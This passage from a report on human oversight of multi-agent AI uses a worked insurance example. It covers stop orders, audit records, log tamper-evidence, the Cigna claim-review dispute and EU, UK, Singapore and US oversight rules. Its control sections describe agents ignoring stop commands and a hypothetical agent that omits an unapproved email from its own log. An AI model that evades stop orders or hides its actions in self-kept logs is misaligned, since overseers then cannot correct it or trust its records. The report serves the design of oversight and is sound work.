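a pause pays when the chance that the alarm is real > cost of the pause ÷ harm it would prevent

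Suppose that pausing the insurer's letters for an hour delays 125 of them, and each delay costs $2, or $250 in total. If the alarm is real, the pause prevents 50 wrong letters that would cost $100 each, or $5,000 in total. The pause therefore saves money on average if the alarm has more than a 5% chance of being real.

Suppose such a fault occurs in one working hour out of 1,000, and the alarm always detects it but also goes off in 1% of the other hours. In 1,000 hours, there will be about 11 alarms, of which one is real. Each alarm therefore has about a 9% chance of being real, which is high enough that the insurer should pause every time. If each delayed letter cost $10, the break-even chance would be 25%, and the insurer would do better to hold only the letters that look suspicious.

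This calculation leaves out the effect of so many false alarms on staff, who may look for a way to switch the alarm off.

A stop can also leave a case half finished. If it takes effect between the letter and the payment, the customer is promised money that doesn't arrive. Aylward distinguishes a graceful shutdown, in which an agent saves its state and closes its connections, from an immediate one. A graceful shutdown suits an agent using a faulty letter template, since a few more seconds will do little harm, but an agent that is deleting a database needs to stop immediately.

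### A stop order at the insurer

At 14:10, a handler finds that platform A has again used an expired policy, and that other letters sent since lunch have the same fault. The handler rejects the letter on the screen and pauses the run. The governance layer stops releasing letters and sends a stop command to all three platforms.

Platform A passes the stop order to the agents it started for policy lookups. One of them misses it and runs until its 30-minute limit. Platform B confirms that it has stopped. Platform C doesn't respond, so the layer blocks its access to the claim files. C may still finish a check, but no letter can be released on the basis of its verdict while the run is paused.

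Twelve letters are waiting in A's own queue. When A tries to send them, the mail system rejects them because they were authorised before the pause. The claims manager withdraws A's access to payments and cancels the affected routine payments, which the insurer was holding until evening.

One payment had no such hold. A handler had approved it at 14:08, and A had sent the instruction straight to the bank. The claims manager withdrew A's access before the bank's confirmation came back, so A can no longer check whether the payment went through. The insurer's stop order doesn't reach the bank, which is a separate organisation. If A sends the instruction again after the restart, the customer could be paid twice, but if nobody does, the customer might not be paid at all.

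Jarmak recommends recording such a result as unknown and checking the outside system before continuing. To do this check, somebody at the insurer needs a way to see the bank's records without using A's credentials. A retry should carry the same reference number as the original instruction, so that the bank can recognise a duplicate. The insurer could also agree a cancellation period with the bank, but customers who urgently need the money would wait longer.

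## What record should a checkpoint leave, and who answers for the result?

After the stop at 14:10, the insurer has to work out which letters were wrong, why platform A used expired policies, and who approved the payment at 14:08. The vendors' logs cover only what each platform did, so the insurer also needs a record of what its own staff saw and decided, linked to those logs to form an accountability trail.

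### What to record

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running many agents, treats a human decision as evidence. The record includes the approver's identity and authority, what they were shown, their decision, the time and any modifications. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, adds the version of the policy in force, along with links to related records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) would also connect the original request, the permissions, the tool call and the data the agent touched.

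The record below has invented details. It covers the water-damage letter after the handler had rejected the first version and found the renewed policy.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Claim 4471, letter version 2, and a payment of €6,500 to the claimant |
| Shared identifier | case-4471, with a link to the record of the rejected version 1 |
| Platforms and models | A drafted the letter (model version 6.1). B (version 3.4) and C (version 12.0) checked it. |
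| Instructions | Standard drafting instructions, version 18, plus the handler's note: "Use the policy in force on 14 March." |
| Material shown to the reviewer | The customer's claim, both policies, both versions of the letter, and the verdicts of B and C on version 2, with the clause each relied on |
| Reviewer | Handler 17, who may approve payments up to €10,000 |
| Time spent | Opened at 10:42 and decided at 10:51 on 20 March 2026 |
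| Decision | Approved the letter and the payment |
| Reason | "Damage on 14 March. Old policy ended 28 February. Renewed policy pays up to €8,000, so the full claim is payable." |
| Changes made | None to version 2. Compared with version 1, the limit rose from €2,000 to €8,000 and the payment from €2,000 to €6,500. |
| Later effect | Letter sent at 10:53. Bank confirmed the payment on 23 March. No complaint by 20 June. |

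The insurer should keep copies of the documents as the handler saw them, because a link may later open a newer version. The decision's later effect isn't known on the day, so staff have to add it afterwards in a new entry that leaves the original unchanged. Without that entry, the insurer can't learn which approvals were mistakes. Brömme would also require records of rejections and policy exceptions, which an organisation that logs only approvals would lose.

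### Joining the vendors' logs

The governance layer can create an identifier, such as "case-4471", when a claim arrives and send it with every request to a platform. If each platform writes that identifier into its own log, an investigator can search all the logs for it and put the entries in order. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* suggests using OpenTelemetry, a common format for collecting records from different software, and W3C Trace Context, a standard way to pass an identifier from one system to the next.

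*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a fictional firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log lists the recipient and the attachment's hash, which changes if the file does. A separate authorisation server's log shows that a user had approved that recipient and that attachment three seconds earlier. The mail gateway's log records a delivery one second later, with the same recipient and hash. Three systems wrote these entries separately, so their agreement is good evidence that the user approved what the agent sent.

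For another email, the agent's log has no identifier and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao classes this case as undecidable. A user may have approved the email, so it would be wrong to report a violation because the surviving records contain no approval. The lost log is a fault to report separately.

The link also breaks when staff copy text from one product into another by hand, because the identifier isn't copied with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping the trail coherent across agents and organisations. In the example, that is the insurer.

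### Why causes are hard to assign

Joined logs give the order of events, but Brömme points out that order doesn't establish cause. Suppose platform A looked up the customer's policy at 08:40 and found only the old one. If the renewal was already in the insurer's database, A's search was at fault. If the renewal arrived at 09:15, the database was out of date. The database's contents were never on A's platform, so A's log can't distinguish these cases unless it includes what the database contained at 08:40.

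Several other things had to go wrong. B and C followed the insurer's instruction to check the letter against the policy A had attached, and the handler's screen didn't show a renewal. Changing any one of these might have prevented the error, so choosing "the cause" partly means deciding who should have acted differently.

An investigator can rerun the case with one thing changed. If A picks the old policy in 18 of 20 reruns, but in only one of 20 when it is instructed to check the dates, the missing instruction is a strong candidate for the cause. These reruns need the original documents, instructions and model version, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model by then. They show what would usually have prevented the error, which may not explain what happened that morning.

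Investigation becomes harder when another organisation holds part of the evidence. An investigator at the insurer can't inspect a repair company's agent without the company's cooperation.

### What a tamper-evident log can show

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes "rejected" to "approved", that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Anyone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash to hide the change. The insurer can guard against this by giving an outside party the latest hash every evening, since a rewritten chain wouldn't match the outsider's copy.

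None of this shows that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the record lists both policies as shown but the screen displayed only one, the chain still protects the false entry. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software keeps. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

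Zhao also proves a more general limit, which is that an agent's own log can't show whether the agent left something out. Suppose one agent sends two approved emails and logs both. A second agent sends the same two emails and a third that nobody approved, but logs only the first two. The two logs are identical, so nobody can tell from the logs alone which agent broke the rule, however securely the software signed them. The organisation needs a second record that the agent doesn't write, such as the mail server's.

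Brömme offers a simple measure of how much the record covers:

coverage = expected events with a valid record ÷ all expected events

Suppose the insurer requires a record for every letter, including those sent without human approval. If the mail server sent 1,000 letters and 985 have a matching record, coverage is 98.5%, and somebody has to investigate the other 15. The total must come from the mail server, because if the insurer counted its own records instead, the 15 unrecorded letters would be left out of the total and coverage would appear to be 100%. Even a true 100% would not include letters sent by another route.

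Disproving a claim about oversight takes much less evidence than supporting it. If an approval log is known to be complete, one refusal without an approval in it disproves the claim that "a person approves every refusal". To support the claim, the insurer would have to match every refusal that went out to an approval. Zhao recommends settling the following before anyone looks at the evidence: the exact policy, the period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. This stops an organisation from narrowing its claim after finding an exception.

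### Approval and review

In Zhao's example, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email to a press address, but the authorisation server held no approval for that recipient and attachment. The chat entry shows only that somebody using that account confirmed something. Zhao would require approvals to specify the details that determine an action's effect, and to be stored in a system the agent doesn't control. One approval could then cover a batch if it lists every item.

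Even a valid approval doesn't show what the reviewer understood, as Zhao and Brömme acknowledge. Evidence of an actual review is indirect and includes which documents the reviewer opened, how long they took, whether their reason mentions facts from the case, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. No single sign is enough, because a reviewer can leave a document open without reading it or paste the same reason into every case.

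The length of time a file was open is most useful for showing that nobody reviewed it. Nobody can read a ten-page claim file in three seconds, but a file that stayed open for ten minutes may still have gone unread.

### The Cigna claim reviews

Cigna, a large US health insurer, used a disputed claim review process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared the treatment a doctor had billed for with a list of diagnoses that justified it. Cigna paid the claim if they matched. Otherwise, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, who could sign off on the denial.

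In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal Cigna documents from 2022. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

One denial was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, himself a doctor, received a letter with a medical director's signature saying the test was not medically necessary. Cigna upheld its decision on appeal, but an independent reviewer found the test justified, and Cigna paid. ProPublica didn't establish how many of the denials were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, and if patients with wrong denials appealed at that rate, appeals would reveal few of those denials.

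Cigna replied in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* that PxDx was simple code matching and involved no AI. It applied to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient had received them, and 94% of the claims it covered were paid automatically. That figure doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the remaining claims.

Cigna addressed that point in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It stated that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another figure.

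One director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to a Cigna scorecard that ProPublica obtained. Those months contain about 330 ordinary working hours, so the director could have spent at most ten seconds on each claim on average, even with no other duties. Cigna later said that ProPublica's copy of its dashboard for those months was inaccurate, but didn't explain how. If the count is roughly right, the director may have had time to compare two codes but not to read a patient's records, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a review.

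Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the software. The federal court disagreed. Its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) held that letting an algorithm decide, as long as a director "pushes the button", conflicts with the plain language of the plan.

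The court decided only whether the patients' allegations, if true, could support a case, and made no finding about what the doctors did. It dismissed the claims for wrongful denial of benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, and it removed three of the six plaintiffs. Claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law went ahead.

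By 24 August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and both sides were still gathering evidence, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The patients proposed to seek approval for a class action in October, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. A record of what each doctor opened, and for how long, could have settled much of the factual dispute with fewer documents.

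### The costs of keeping records

The same timing data can put pressure on careful reviewers. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a former medical director who mostly checked nurses' recommendations rather than PxDx denials. A monthly dashboard let more than 70 of Cigna's doctors compare their output. It listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance.

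The reporters worked out a formula that reproduced 87% of the doctors' scores:

score = (number of cases × minutes allotted per case) ÷ minutes worked

A doctor who works 160 hours and decides 1,680 cases allotted four minutes each scores 70%. One who spends eight minutes on each case can't score above 50%, however accurate the decisions are. Day found serious mistakes in the files, including one that named a newborn's mother as the patient. In 2020, Cigna told her to raise her score to 70% or risk losing her job.

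Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it expected thorough reviews. It said the dashboard mainly helped it plan staffing, but that managers might use it to discuss a doctor whose figures differed greatly from their peers'. Even by Cigna's account, managers could use data collected for planning to discuss one doctor's performance.

An insurer that records review times should limit who can see individual handlers' times, and should never judge speed without also considering the detection rate. Times pooled over a team are enough to show whether the workload is too high, but an auditor investigating a disputed letter may still need one handler's times.

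Keeping a full copy of the reviewer's screen reduces customers' privacy because it puts medical or financial details into another database, where more people may see them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends different views of the record for different people. An auditor would see model versions, permissions and overrides, while a customer would see only the action that affected them, its basis, who was responsible and how to challenge it.

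Removing an entry from a chained log breaks the chain. The insurer can keep the letters in a separate store and put only their hashes in the chain, so that it can delete a letter without breaking the chain. Brömme notes that sending each hash to an outside party immediately, rather than in batches, fixes its time more precisely but costs more and reveals more about the organisation's activity.

Reviewers' time also costs money. If writing a reason takes one minute, writing reasons for 300 letters a day takes five hours, or $200 at $40 an hour. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* proposes keeping complete records only for high-risk operations and standard records for the rest. The insurer could require written reasons only for refusals and large shortfalls.

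### Does a signature shift the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a common pattern of blame after accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which operators took much of the blame for failures that also involved the design of their systems.

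Green makes a related criticism, that human oversight policies can shift accountability from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on a website hosted by the European Commission, calls this arrangement "human-as-shield". Its example is a radiologist who signs off on 1,000 AI readings in a shift. Over eight hours, that leaves less than 30 seconds for each. The signature still carries legal liability, although nobody could have properly reviewed the readings in that time.

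The post concludes that human review can't work at all, because lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading US firm, filed briefs containing citations that AI had invented. That case shows that careful professionals can miss errors, but not that they always do. Zhu and colleagues found far fewer critical failures when people approved a few large decisions with good information. The post is more persuasive about records. If automated tools both do the work and write the compliance reports, everyone may have a paper trail even though nobody has checked the facts.

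An organisation can address Elish's concern by giving a named owner the authority, information, tools and time that Jarmak requires, so that whoever answers for a decision also controls it. If nobody is named, everyone may assume that someone else is checking.

The reply holds only if the organisation provides those conditions in practice. Day had the expertise and the formal power to decide, but her employer pressed her to decide faster. A good record can clear a reviewer as well as implicate one. If it shows that the renewed policy wasn't on the handler's screen, or that the handler had already reviewed 200 letters that day, the insurer can't reasonably blame the handler alone.

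### Who answers for the error?

A sensible starting point is to hold each party responsible for what it could have controlled. The table applies this to the first arrangement for the water-damage claim, in which the insurer offered €2,000 instead of €6,500.

| What the record shows | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The handler had both policies and enough time, but approved €2,000. | The handler, to the insurer. If many handlers do the same, the fault is probably in the training or the screen. |
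| The screen showed only the old policy, or the workload left seconds for each letter. | The insurer, which designed the checkpoint |
| A's vendor had promised to find the policy in force, but its search ignored the dates. | A's vendor, to the insurer, under their contract |
| B's vendor changed its model, and the new version stopped checking dates. | B's vendor, if it had agreed to give notice and didn't. The insurer, if it had notice but didn't test the new version. |

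In every row, the insurer owes the customer the missing €4,500. The customer has a contract with the insurer and may not know the platforms exist. The insurer can try to recover its costs from a vendor, but only if their contract allows it and the records show where the fault arose.

Vendors and their customers also share the work of keeping those records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to build logging that captures an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning. The organisations that deploy the agents have to configure this logging for their own work and protect the logs.

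Brömme adds that whoever runs the agents shouldn't also control the evidence about them. At the insurer, the claims department could run the agents that handle the letters while internal audit keeps the records. A small firm without an audit department could use an outside service or put someone who doesn't run the agents in charge of the log.

The doctors' signatures on the denials have not kept Cigna from being sued. The patients named two Cigna companies as defendants and none of the doctors. But ProPublica printed several doctors' names next to the number of claims each had denied, so those doctors took some of the public blame for a process that Cigna had designed.

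## What do laws and official frameworks require?

European law addresses human review through the EU's AI Act, which regulates certain AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulates certain decisions about people. The difference matters when a case passes through several platforms, because several systems may contribute to one decision. Singapore and the US federal government rely mainly on guidance, which private companies don't have to follow.

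### The AI Act's rules on oversight and logs

The AI Act's oversight rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others have a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

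Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. Providers must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

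These requirements concern what overseers are able to do. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output. A system could come with a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and its reviewers could still miss most errors, as Anthropic's testers did. A regulator might argue that this isn't "effective" oversight, but the Act sets no minimum detection rate that would settle the question.

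Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means working out who someone is from a distance, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database. If a shopping centre could lawfully use such a system and it matched a visitor to a list of known shoplifters, staff could not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority had separately confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities don't need the second person if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

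Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems: the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't expressly require a log of who reviewed an output or what was on their screen.

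Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. If a claimant disputes a decision after seven months, the provider and the deployer may both have lawfully deleted their logs, unless another law or the system's purpose requires a longer period.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant. If it has reason to think normal use may create a serious risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Financial institutions, including insurers, can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules they already have under financial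 law.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The lawmakers blamed delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

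Systems already on the market when the duties begin remain exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could therefore have one platform that must comply and another, sold a year earlier, that need not. The amendment also softened a duty covering all AI systems. Providers and deployers must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

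### When does a person's involvement count?

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

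An organisation can't avoid the rule just by having an employee click "approve". Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require the person overseeing a decision to have the authority and competence to change it, and to consider all the relevant data. An employee who sees only platform A's permission prompt, and not the claim file or the other platforms' verdicts, would probably not meet this standard. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, AI governance researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations can take cues from the GDPR when planning oversight under the AI Act.

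The EU's Court of Justice ruled in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that Article 22 can apply to an organisation that produces a score, even when another organisation uses the score to make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a lender refused the loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan.

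The court was concerned that the narrow reading would leave the applicant without effective protection, because the lender usually couldn't explain how the score came about and the agency could say it had decided nothing. After the judgment, an organisation can't assume that a human step at the end removes an earlier system from Article 22. Whether the article applies depends on how much the later decision relies on the earlier output.

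The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act allows more automated decisions than the GDPR does, but keeps tighter limits on those using sensitive data such as health records. For significant automated decisions, people must still receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

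In *Human review*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, advises that reviewers should be independent, qualified and able to influence senior decisions, with a caseload that leaves enough time for each task. Organisations should log each override and the reason for it. If an outside company does the reviewing, organisations should check that it does so at the right stage. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which organisations give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful, much like a test with seeded errors.

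The ICO's advice fits the evidence on reviewers better than Article 14 does, because it covers workload and testing. But the ICO also wants providers and deployers to keep separate review processes. With three vendors, this could mean that individual systems are reviewed but nobody reviews their combined result.

### Singapore and the United States

IMDA's 2026 framework for agentic AI is voluntary, although Singapore's ordinary laws still apply to whatever an organisation's agents do. The framework deals more directly with several agents working together than the European laws do. It recommends testing agents individually and together, training the people who approve their actions, and regularly auditing whether that human oversight still works. It also advises organisations to divide responsibilities clearly among their own teams and outside suppliers.

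In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum on how US federal agencies must manage "high-impact" AI. The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. This test resembles the one in SCHUFA. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train their operators, and provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. People affected should have a way to appeal. The memorandum does not bind private companies.

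Private companies can voluntarily use the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It advises organisations to define and document how people oversee AI, assign responsibility for switching systems off, and plan for failures in products bought from others. A US insurer's binding rules would come mainly from state law, since states do most insurance regulation.

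| Rule or framework | Does it bind? | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | One high-risk system, possibly made up of several |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | One decision about one person, including an earlier score that largely determines it |
| UK law on automated decisions | Yes | One significant decision about one person |
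| ICO guidance on human review | Not by itself, but it sets out the regulator's expectations | An organisation's review process |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | A system of agents, including the suppliers' roles |
| OMB memorandum | Yes, on federal agencies | One use of AI by an agency |
| NIST framework | No | An organisation's AI systems, including bought ones |

### Is the insurer a provider or a deployer?

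The system the insurer uses for claim letters may not count as high-risk. Annex III covers insurance only where AI assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. According to the law firm William Fry, the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems used solely for claims management from this category. The water-damage letter concerns a home insurance claim, so Articles 12, 14 and 26 probably wouldn't apply to it even after December 2027.

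Other laws still impose requirements. The insurer decides why and how the platforms use its customers' data, which makes it the "controller" responsible under the GDPR. If a letter refusing most of a claim goes out without meaningful human involvement, Article 22 probably applies, because the letter affects what the customer receives under a contract. EU insurance law also keeps an insurer fully responsible for work it outsources. A 2025 opinion from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, includes human oversight in its expectations for how insurers govern AI that isn't high-risk.

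The insurer might also sell life insurance and use the same three platforms to set premiums. Platform A would estimate an applicant's risk, B and C would check the estimate, and A's agent would send the offer. This use is high-risk. Each vendor would be a provider if it supplied its product for this purpose, and the insurer would be a deployer.

General-purpose products complicate this division. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a product's intended purpose would depend on everything the vendor publishes about it. If the vendor presents the product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose would include those uses. Forbidding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough to exclude them if the vendor's advertising promotes them.

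If the vendor clearly excludes insurance pricing and the insurer uses the product for it anyway, the insurer may become the provider under Article 25. DLA Piper (2026) explains that this can happen to users of tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, because the user decides what the tool is for. Under the draft guidelines, a deployer also takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. A company that expected only to train its overseers and keep its logs could then also be responsible for the system's design.

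### Could every platform comply while nobody oversees the result?

In the life insurance example, each vendor could design its product for oversight and supply instructions, and the insurer could assign one trained person to each platform. The person overseeing A would check that it had used the applicant's answers correctly, and the other two would check that B and C were working as their vendors described. If all three platforms relied on the same outdated medical table, everyone might do their job properly and the applicant would still get the wrong premium.

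On one reading of the AI Act, this arrangement would break the law. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one when their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The three platforms would then form a single high-risk system, and Article 14 would require that people be able to oversee it as a whole, even if the work were split among vendors.

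On this reading, the insurer would probably be responsible as the combined system's provider, because it chose the platforms, connected them and put the combination into use for its own business. Article 25 would help it fulfil that role by requiring suppliers of parts to agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs. As a deployer, the insurer must also ensure that the input data it controls is relevant, and an outdated medical table in its own database would probably not meet that requirement.

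The GDPR supports the same conclusion, because the applicant receives one decision and has the same rights however many platforms produced it. If nobody with the relevant facts and the power to change the premium took part, the decision is solely automated, even if three people were monitoring the platforms.

These rules can also be read as leaving a gap. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. The guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk. Treating three platforms as one system for that purpose doesn't establish who the provider of the combination is or who must watch the connections. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities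 under Article 25.

The Act also starts from the individual system. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that an AI agent will typically be an AI system in its own right. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles the Act defines. Two vendors could each reasonably believe that the other, or the customer, was responsible for a handoff.

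Logging has a similar weakness. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carries out, and such logs may not show them. Complete system logs from three platforms could still fail to show that no one had compared the premium with the application.

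Gaube and colleagues accept that several people, or even several organisations, can share oversight if each has an explicit task. The three employees in the example have clear tasks, but none covers the whole premium.

The first reading is stronger when one organisation assembles a chain for one high-risk purpose. The organisation knows what the combination is for, controls how the parts connect and makes the final decision. It would be odd if it could escape the Act's oversight duties by buying three products instead of one. The uncertainty about the guidelines gives the insurer a reason to record who is responsible for the whole chain, which it can do now with little effort.

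The argument that a gap exists is more convincing where a chain crosses organisations. Suppose the insurer's agent negotiates a repair price with a building company's agent. The two firms have opposing interests and didn't design a joint system, so it is hard to say that their agents share one intended purpose. Each firm may oversee its own agent properly while neither checks whether the agreed repair will fix the damage.

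Article 22 might not fill this gap. SCHUFA covers an output that someone else draws on strongly, but the final price may depend on many small concessions by both agents, none of them decisive. The customer could complain to the insurer about the result, and their insurance contract may entitle them to a proper repair. For someone to check the repair plan before work begins, the insurer and the building company would probably have to require it in their own contract.
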